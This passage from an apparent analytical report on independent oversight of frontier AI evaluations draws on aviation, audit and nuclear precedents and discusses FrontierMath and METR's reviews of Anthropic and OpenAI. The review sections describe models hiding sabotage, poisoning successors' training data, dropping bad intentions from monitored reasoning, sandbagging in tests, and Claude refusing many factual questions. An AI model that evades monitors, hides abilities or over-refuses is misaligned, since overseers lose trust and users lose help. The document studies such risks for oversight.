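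Congress also ordered an expert review, which finished in February 2024. After more than 250 interviews, the reviewers unanimously concluded in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* that Boeing's new reporting lines had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Although the reporting lines had changed "on paper", some engineers had hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

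When the panel asked for measurements showing whether the changes worked, Boeing provided none. Two months after the review, the engineers' union, SPEEA (2024), alleged that managers had retaliated against two members who had insisted on re-examining earlier engineering work for the FAA. The union filed a complaint to obtain Boeing's report on the incident. The allegation doesn't prove retaliation, and outsiders can't easily check such claims when the company holds the evidence.

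The firewall also had drawbacks. Some employees told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with representatives, because a heated discussion could look like interference. The panel thought that a lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering. AI testers would have a similar problem if they couldn't ask the people who trained a model how to get its best performance. If they kept a written record of such conversations instead of banning them, a reviewer could check whether a request for help had turned into pressure.

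Boeing's representatives had protections that a developer's internal testers usually lack. The FAA can reject a representative whom the company chooses, and a law penalises interference. The panel found that retaliation was still possible. An AI developer that only moves its testers to another department would probably protect them less. Outside oversight also has limits. FAA staff described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the representatives and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

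### FrontierMath and its late disclosures

The research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark to test models on very difficult mathematics. It paid independent mathematicians to contribute problems, which made the project expensive. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it approached several potential funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.

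Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement. Epoch got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December, and then disclosed the partnership. But it didn't yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. It did so only after the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement.

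Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch acknowledged that its agreement with the company allowed it to tell them this much, and that it should have communicated better. The delay in telling them mattered because a mathematician might reasonably refuse to write test questions for a developer that would see the answers, or at least ask how the developer could use them. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

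The separation between the problems and OpenAI's training staff was weak. Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. OpenAI controlled both the training and most of the material, so it could have broken the agreement without anyone outside noticing. It has denied using the data to guide the development of o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. Access to scores is also a risk, even if no problem ever enters the training data, because a team can try several versions of a model or its instructions and keep whichever scores best.

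Epoch's remedy was to set aside 50 problems and withhold their solutions from OpenAI. *bruce's Shortform* pointed out that this private set did not yet exist when the controversy began, and Epoch's account describes it as unfinished. It therefore couldn't have verified the score OpenAI had announced in December, although The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that this set had kept independent testing possible.

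### What 50 held-out problems can detect

FrontierMath's 50 problems are only partly held out, because OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions. OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them, but that would take effort and would be hard to do by accident, so hiding the solutions still helps.

The evaluator can compare the model's score on the 50 problems with its score on the other 250. If the two groups are equally hard, a large gap suggests that the developer's access to the solutions has helped the model. Some gap will appear by chance, however. Its typical size is:

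standard error = √[p(1 − p) × (1/250 + 1/50)]

Here p is the share of problems the model would solve without any leak. If p is 25%, the standard error is about 6.7 percentage points, and a gap has to reach about 13 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. A leak that raised the score from 25% to 32% could easily go unnoticed. More held-out problems would make the comparison more sensitive, but writing each one takes a specialist's time, and a field like virology may have no specialists left to write them.

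The comparison also depends on which problems the evaluator holds out. The FrontierMath problems varied a lot in difficulty, and bruce noted that some were closer to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, than to research. If the held-out problems happened to be harder than the rest, an honest developer would appear to have cheated. Choosing them at random within each level of difficulty would reduce this risk.

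### Two scores for o3

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April and measured about 10%. The two scores show that a developer and an outside evaluator can get very different results from what looks like the same test.

The gap has several possible innocent explanations. OpenAI tested an earlier version of o3 than the one it released, and allowed it a lot of computing time per problem. It also used an early collection of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one of 290. Nobody has shown how much of the gap each difference explains.

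The gap is also not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so training on them should have raised Epoch's score as well. To check for such training, Epoch would need to compare scores on problems OpenAI had seen with scores on problems it hadn't, using the same model and settings. The two o3 scores are a better reason to publish those settings and to state whether the tested model is the one customers will get.

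OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath also limits who can investigate a disputed score. Epoch can test any developer's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else. An outside group that doubted OpenAI's score would need OpenAI's consent to see the test.

### Private servers and secure computing

An evaluator can hide the answers fairly easily by keeping them on its own server and grading the model's responses itself. The questions remain exposed, because the evaluator sends them over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and could record everything they receive. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping such records, but the evaluator has little chance of checking that it complies.

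Moving the model to the evaluator's server keeps the questions hidden from the developer, but the developer then has to hand over the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Few developers would take that risk with their best model, and a small evaluator might not be able to protect the weights.

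Secure computing can let an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets. One method uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test. The computer's chip then produces a signed record of the program inside the enclave, so both can check that nobody has changed it. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share, such as an overall score.

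The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a small stand-in model. The trial showed that the steps could work together, but a frontier model needs many more chips, and all of them must be part of the protected system. Cyber tests are even harder because an agent may need tools and internet access, and each outside connection is another way for secrets to leak.

A sealed test also makes mistakes harder to find. If the evaluator sees only a score, it can't tell whether the model lacked the skill, refused to answer or misunderstood the format. It can ask for the model's full responses, but these may repeat the questions, so the developer would have to release them without reading them. The developer may object that the responses could contain dangerous material or reveal how the model works. The Frontier Model Forum mentions a similar difficulty with repeating a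 developer's tests, because the tests may depend on trade secrets or on computer systems that the developer can't share safely.

An enclave also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the right model. The developer could submit a version that hides its abilities, or release a different one later. To detect a switch, the evaluator could record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights and compare it with that of the released model, if someone trustworthy can inspect the released one. A matching fingerprint still wouldn't show whether the test questions were good.

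### What experts carry in their heads

Storing a private test on a server or in an enclave does not make its writers forget it. Suppose a virologist writes questions for such a test and later joins the developer. The virologist can keep a promise never to repeat a question and still know that the test is mostly about, say, cultures that fail to grow. The virologist might suggest adding more training material on that subject simply because it is important, and the added material would raise the model's score. A search of the training data for copied questions would not detect this.

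Knowledge also passes from developers to evaluators. A former employee of the developer who writes tests for an evaluator will remember which tasks the model did poorly on. They can use this knowledge to write a sharper test or, if they want to protect the developer, one that misleadingly makes the model look harmless. A firewall that blocked this knowledge would remove that risk, but also the reason for hiring them.

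Evaluators can limit how much of a test any one writer sees. Suppose ten people each write 30 of a test's 300 questions without seeing anyone else's, and a model would score 25% without leaked answers. If one writer leaked all 30 of their questions and answers, and the model got them all right, its score would rise to 32.5%. If a single expert had written the whole test, a leak could raise the score to 100%. Recording who has seen each question would also let the evaluator retire the questions a writer has seen when that writer leaves to work for a developer.

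Dividing up the questions requires several qualified writers, and reviewers have to see other people's questions to find mistakes in them. Small fields are short of both writers and reviewers. The 57 virologists who helped write the Virology Capabilities Test were enough to divide the work, but each of them now knows some of what the test contains. A speaker of a low-resource language who builds both the model and the test has no one to divide the work with.

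## Rotation and cooling-off periods

If a virologist who wrote questions for a private test later joins the developer, the evaluator can retire those questions. This protects the next test but doesn't correct any findings the virologist softened while hoping for the job. A cooling-off period reduces the temptation to soften findings by making the virologist wait, often for a year, before working for the developer. Evaluators who spend several years with one developer may also come to like its staff, accept their explanations too readily and stop questioning methods they approved themselves. Rotation addresses this by replacing evaluators after a fixed time, even if they have no interest in working for the developer.

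Rotation gives evaluators a reason to look for another job before their posting ends, and the developer is an obvious place to look. A cooling-off period reduces the risk that they will seek a job there, but the developer can still informally promise to hire them a year later.

### Limits for auditors, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

The United States has rules of both kinds:

| Who | What the rule limits | Period |
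|---|---|---|
| Lead and review partners on a listed company's audit | Time with one client, then time away | 5 years, then 5 |
| Certain other partners on the audit | Time with one client, then time away | 7 years, then 2 |
| Members of the audit team | Wait before overseeing the client's financial reporting | 1 year |
| Certain senior bank examiners | Wait before paid work for a bank they supervised | 1 year |
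| Resident inspectors at nuclear sites | Time at one site | 10 years, with exceptions |

The audit limits date from 2003, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tightened its rules after the energy company Enron collapsed. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* set the five- and seven-year limits and allowed exemptions for certain small accounting firms. Previously, lead partners could stay for seven years and return after two, according to Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017). Partners with the seven-year limit still take a two-year break, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011).

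SEC staff also said that a partner who changed audit firms but kept the same client could not restart the rotation period (reproduced in PwC 2003). The years at the old firm still counted, so the partner could lead the audit for only two more. An AI evaluator who changed organisations but went on testing the same developer would need similar treatment.

Under the audit cooling-off rule, if a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting too soon, the whole audit firm stops being independent of that client, as the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2003) explains. This gives the firm a strong reason to monitor its staff. In AI evaluation, however, the same rule could disqualify the only suitable evaluator after a single departure.

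The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. From 1997 to September 2025, it limited them to seven years at one site. In 2024 it issued guidance that allowed exceptions to this limit, while other guidance still allowed none. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistency could damage the NRC's reputation and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest.

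The commissioners then raised the limit to ten years because the NRC was still struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Hanson (2025) noted in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that the old limit forced inspectors, who live near the plants they oversee, to move at least every seven years. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) made the same change for the most sensitive fuel facilities.

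NRC staff thought other safeguards would reveal an inspector who had lost objectivity. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* describes several. Managers try to watch each inspector at work at least once a year, and they record a judgement of the inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review. They consider whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and how the company's staff respond to questions. A long posting can also produce grudges, and the manual treats antagonism, like partiality, as a loss of objectivity.

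Inspectors must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. But in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) gives a red rating to the NRC's measure of inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience. Aird blames a government shutdown and expects the rating to recover in 2026. Still, one of the safeguards meant to make longer postings acceptable fell short in the year the NRC approved them.

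### Effects on company audits

Some of the best evidence for rotation comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) measured audit quality using audit adjustments, the corrections auditors make to a company's draft accounts. Each adjustment means an auditor found a fault and acted on it, so the measure covers both parts of DeAngelo's formula. They found that audit quality was higher in the years immediately before and after a compulsory change of partner.

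A new partner may notice things that the old one had stopped seeing. The old partner, knowing that a colleague will soon read the files, has a reason to correct mistakes before leaving. Accounting and Business' *Quality audit* (2018) reports that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. Estimating rotation's effect would also require knowing how often auditors changed the accounts in other years.

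*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) covers 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audits improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, especially in provinces with less concentrated audit markets and less developed legal systems, but not where a few large firms dominated. This is discouraging for AI evaluation, which also depends on a few organisations, though Chinese audit firms are a distant comparison.

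A much larger US study found little benefit from rotation. Gipper and colleagues used confidential data from the US audit regulator on more than 3,300 companies from 2008 to 2014, including 3,852 changes of partner. On average, audit quality didn't fall over a partner's five-year term, and there was little sign that it rose when a new partner arrived. The study was large enough to detect quite small effects. One measure was accruals, the part of a company's profit that depends on accounting judgement rather than cash received. The study could have detected a change in accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets per year, or $700,000 for a company with $1 billion in assets.

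The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to their past accounts in the first two years after a change of partner, which is what we would expect if new partners were finding old mistakes.

Changing partners also had drawbacks. In the first year, audit hours rose because new partners had to learn about the client, and fees fell because they were in a weaker position to ask for more money. Gipper and colleagues think the extra work may have kept quality from falling. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2020), another US study found some signs of worse audits under new partners, perhaps because they knew less about the client.

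These results don't show that the five-year limit is useless, because all the partners in the US data were subject to it, and five years may be too short for familiarity to do much harm. To test whether the limit helps, researchers would need to compare these partners with similar ones who could stay for ten or fifteen years.

Replacing several people at once had clearer effects. When a new lead partner arrived together with a new review partner or senior manager, companies corrected past accounts more often, and auditors reported more weaknesses in the companies' financial controls. New audit firms also reported more of these weaknesses, but the regulator found more faults in their audits, which suggests they didn't yet know their clients well. Some of these companies may have changed auditors because they were already in trouble, so the change may not explain all the extra faults.

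A break may not end a close relationship. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that Chinese partners who returned to former clients tended to qualify their approval of the accounts less often, which suggests more favourable treatment. The partners who return may be those who already got on best with the client, so the break did not necessarily cause this. Under the NRC's stricter rule for fuel facilities, inspectors should not normally return to the same facility, even after a posting elsewhere.

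### How many evaluators rotation needs

Suppose that k developers each have m evaluators, who serve tours of t years and then spend c years away from all evaluation. Each person is available for t years out of every t + c, so keeping every post filled requires:

people needed = k × m × (t + c) ÷ t

If five developers have four evaluators each, there are 20 posts to fill. With two-year tours followed by two years away, filling them takes 40 qualified people. The table shows how that number changes with other periods.

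| Length of tour | 1 year away | 2 years away | 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 5 years | 24 | 28 | 40 |
| 10 years | 22 | 24 | 30 |

Handovers add to these numbers. At fuel facilities, the NRC typically allows about three months for the old and new inspectors to overlap. For the 20 posts, the same overlap would require an average of 2.5 more people with two-year tours, or 0.5 with ten-year tours.

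Audit firms can avoid most of this cost because a partner who leaves one client can go straight to another. AI evaluators could do the same. An evaluator who spends t years at each of the other k − 1 developers stays away from the first for (k − 1) × t years. No extra people are needed, apart from handovers, as long as:

(k − 1) × t ≥ c

With five developers and two-year tours, evaluators would spend eight years away from each developer, far more than the required two. With only two developers, they would still be away for the required two years. But if the required break were five years, each evaluator could work only four years out of every seven, and filling the two developers' eight posts would take 14 people.

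Moving evaluators between developers could compromise secrecy, because an evaluator who has just left one developer may know things that would help a rival. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a cooling-off period before evaluators join a competitor would reduce this risk. If developers also demanded a similar wait before an evaluator could assess a competitor, the field would need more evaluators to cover for those who were waiting.

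The evaluators' skills also have to be useful at more than one developer. A virologist can test any general-purpose model, but there may be only one team building models for a small language. With one developer, (k − 1) × t is zero, so any break requires more people. Four posts with two-year tours and two-year breaks would need eight experts. If evaluators could never return, the posts would need two new experts a year, and a pool of 12 would run out in six years.

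### Proposals for AI evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose lead author was a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, suggests that evaluators who work inside developers could rotate between successive reviews and observe a cooling-off period before joining the developer they assessed or one of its competitors. Developers have a reason to want the cooling-off period for competitors, since it protects their secrets. They have less reason to want one for themselves, since it would stop them from hiring people who already know their systems. An evaluation organisation may therefore have to insist on the second.

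Rotation would have made little difference to the first two embedded assessments, which lasted three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI. It will matter more if evaluators stay for years, as they could under Anthropic's promise of ongoing access.

The GovAI paper warns that cooling-off periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. A virologist could spend the year at a university, but someone whose only specialty is testing AI models would have fewer places to go. People also move from developers to evaluators, and AEF-1's employment question does not cover those moves. However, the paper describes a blanket ban on people with past ties to developers as impractical and undesirable in such a small field.

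If there are too few people to rotate, the paper suggests that colleagues who don't work at the developer could periodically review the findings. This would take far fewer people. If reviewing three months of findings took two weeks, one person could cover five developers by working 40 weeks a year, whereas rotation with two-year tours and breaks would need 20 extra people.

Such a reviewer would have no personal loyalty to the developer's staff, but would still work for an organisation that may depend on the developer for access. The problems the reviewer could catch would also depend on what the developer let them see. A draft report is enough to show that a conclusion goes beyond its evidence, but the reviewer might need the original records to notice that the evaluator never tried an obvious test. The developer may not allow those records outside its offices.

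Evaluators at two developers could also swap places for a week each year, much as NRC inspectors visit other sites. This would give each developer a fresh look at its systems without requiring more evaluators, but both would have to trust a visitor who normally works at a competitor.

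## Outside experts who challenge the developer's own tests and conclusions

In adversarial review, the developer's specialists design a test and draw conclusions from its results, and outside experts look for faults in the test and the conclusions. This takes the outside experts much less time than writing a test themselves. For example, 57 virologists wrote the 322 questions in the original Virology Capabilities Test. If checking a question took 20 minutes, one virologist could check them all in about 107 hours, or less than three weeks of work.

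The developer still chooses what to test. If its specialists test a skill that attackers don't need, a reviewer who only checks the questions will only improve a test of the wrong skill. Reviewers also have to challenge the developer's argument by asking which threats it leaves out and which evidence, if false, would change the conclusion.

### From first draft to published review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an outside review of Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic divided the argument into three general claims about the models and nine ways sabotage could contribute to a catastrophe, which gave METR specific statements to dispute.

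On 20 August 2025 Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft and its planned redactions. Soon afterwards it also shared a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR replied with a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. METR managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

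METR then asked for more detail in five areas. One was Anthropic's answer that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. In response, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and people who monitor its reasoning would then miss them.

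An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The count can fall like this because the developer fixed its report or because it persuaded the reviewer to drop some issues. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the issues, but readers of the final review can't compare the two lists. For each of its next two reviews, METR published one version on the original report and another on the revised report, and recommended the first to readers.

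METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost instinctively, without reasoning about them in writing. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model had limited abilities. It had to take some of the evidence on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between successive models. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts, so METR had some influence on the document it reviewed.

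### Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has since reviewed more of Anthropic's reports, and its objections have grown sharper.

| Review | What METR saw in private | Main dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal critique, checklist answers | Whether the model could hide bad goals | Anthropic revised its account of training pressure |
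| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, draft internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Weak evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities | Anthropic sent METR a revised report |
| May 2026, automated research | Survey questions, monitoring results, internal review | Whether a staff survey could support the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
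| November 2026, automated research | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Whether models had crossed an early-warning threshold | Anthropic later announced that it had met the threshold |

In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR doubted the evidence about the model's goals because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before release would not have.

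METR also dropped or downgraded some objections after private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had automatically scanned for training tasks that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of those. In another exchange, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on covert sabotage had flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught. Neither the basic check nor the flaws in the sabotage experiment were disclosed in the risk report.

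The May review concerned whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of Anthropic's tests for this had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that the survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 1%.

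Five of the 16 participants at first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Even with the count corrected, the procedure was lopsided, because following up only on the worrying answers can correct mistakes that overstate the danger but not those that understate it. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-ups, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

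METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any important field. A developer can be right about a model on poor evidence, and if nobody objects, it may rely on the same kind of evidence for a more capable model.

The May review also had a gap in the fields where experts are scarcest. Anthropic had assumed that AI research would be automated early enough to warn of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this likely, but didn't investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later disclosed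 a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in a classifier, and gave one chemical and biological risk a worse rating as a result. Reviewers who work from a developer's documents will struggle to find a fault that the developer has not noticed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

METR reviewed two sections of that August report. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review of the section on misalignment, based only on Anthropic's internal version. The November review went much further, drawing on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concerned a threshold that Anthropic had changed since its previous report. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic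 meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Anthropic's public report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but only "roughly two" shows how close the company was to its own limit. An outsider would have had to read both versions of the report to notice the difference.

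METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its securities filing that week, Anthropic conceded only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it announced that it had done so, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The timing doesn't show that METR's review caused the change.

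In all four reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low. That may be correct, but it means nobody has seen what would happen if METR wanted to publish the opposite conclusion. The terms for publishing one have improved. In May, Anthropic could veto the whole review. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

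### Recommendations on OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and alter. OpenAI can't recall the model or add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so the effects of a mistake in its tests would be permanent. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a method they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025). They wanted to know whether an attacker could raise it to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own framework requires strong safeguards.

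OpenAI asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill for such large experiments. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on an earlier model, then questioned the researchers. Between them they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

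METR made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, while the table in METR (2025) adds up to eight. METR considered one further recommendation partly met, which may explain the difference. Dividing its figures by urgency shows where OpenAI was most willing to act:

| Type of recommendation | Urgent: adopted / made | Other: adopted / made |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 4 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
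| Additional tests | 1 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 / 1 |
| Other information | 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Total | 5 / 6 | 3 / 11 |

One urgent recommendation concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten the expert score on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so the result could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and reran every model on a corrected version. Following another recommendation, it trained gpt-oss on protocols containing deliberate errors. This would tend to raise the model's score, so the reviewers' recommendations did not all favor the result OpenAI would have liked.

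OpenAI only partly met one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High. It replied that it used a "holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model stayed below High. METR could improve the measurements behind that conclusion but couldn't check where OpenAI had set the threshold.

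OpenAI also set narrow limits on the review. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft. METR complied and says its conclusions stayed the same. The comparison would have shown readers how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, the one urgent matter still in dispute.

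### Rival developers as reviewers

Staff at other developers have the skills that METR says it lacks, and including them would enlarge the pool of outside experts. In the earlier invented example, only 15 virologists had clearance and no tie to a developer. If five developers each employed three more virologists with clearance, any one developer could also turn to the 12 at its rivals, for a total of 27.

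In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies switched off some external safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. It was more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful.

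Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that the companies weren't simply attacking each other. But the exercise tested models that were already released, and neither company examined the other's unpublished risk arguments. OpenAI also cautioned against exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. Even experts can be weak at elicitation when they don't know a rival's model well.

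A rival developer that reviews a model can gain customers by exaggerating its faults. It can also go easy on a competitor that will soon review it, or whose failure might bring stricter rules for everyone. Such leniency is easy when two developers review each other, since each can punish the other for a harsh review. Developers could instead review in a ring, where each reviews the next and none reviews its own reviewer. They would also have to publish enough of the evidence for others to spot exaggeration.

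Keeping a developer's information confidential is a harder problem. An Anthropic researcher who read OpenAI's unredacted report could not forget a useful training method described in it, and METR's review of Anthropic depended on that kind of material. Rivals are better suited to checking test questions, grading and elicitation than to reading about how a competitor trains its models.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

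The US nuclear industry has used staff from other companies as reviewers for more than four decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people at work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

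INPO keeps the grades from the public, which encourages staff to be frank, but shows them to the industry's chief executives. The companies' mutual insurer also considers them when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore costs a company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers.

Nuclear power companies have a strong reason to be strict with one another. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against them all. Many of the companies also served separate regions, so reviewers seldom judged a competitor for the same customers. AI developers have some of the same incentive to be strict, but they compete directly and keep more of their methods secret.

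Confidential peer review has failed even in this favourable setting. INPO had repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, because the people who heard the criticism could ignore it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism carried much more weight and helped to force changes among the company's leaders.

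### Agreeing on the test in advance

A developer and its critic can argue indefinitely over a test that only one of them designed. Adversarial collaboration prevents some of these arguments by having opponents agree on a test before either sees the results. Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman described the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), using a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman that Mellers arbitrated.

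Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that people often judge a woman named Linda more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate how many women in a group fit each description, and that some people had misread "and" as adding the two groups together. He proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are". Kahneman expected "who are" to remove the error, but not "and are".

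Asking for numbers did not remove the error with any of the wordings. But when the researchers removed the unrelated items around the key ones, the error disappeared with both of Hertwig's wordings. The two men still interpreted the findings differently, but both accepted the results, and neither could dismiss the experiment as the other's.

No published AI evaluation seems to have used the full method, in which the two sides design a test together, put their predictions on record and use an arbiter. The Forecasting Research Institute came close in 2024, when it brought together people worried about AI catastrophe and people who doubted it. They looked for questions about the future whose answers would change their minds, including whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. The participants made forecasts but did not design or run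 the tests.

The method would have suited Anthropic's staff survey. Before anyone replied, METR and Anthropic could have agreed on the wording, the number of employees and the rules for following up on answers, and each could have written down which result would change its mind. They would probably have noticed that the lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50%. METR suggested a first step toward such an arrangement to OpenAI, in which developers could share their thresholds with outside reviewers before each evaluation.

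Adversarial collaboration takes longer than an ordinary review and needs a third person as arbiter whom both sides trust. In virology, an arbiter may be easier to find than another reviewer, because the two sides can provide the virology expertise and the arbiter mainly has to know how to design a fair experiment.

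## Repeating the tests outside the developer

In most of the reviews described so far, outsiders read a developer's tests and disputed its conclusions, but the developer still produced the scores. In a replication, a different group runs the test with the same or equivalent materials to see whether the result holds.

### What each kind of repeat can catch

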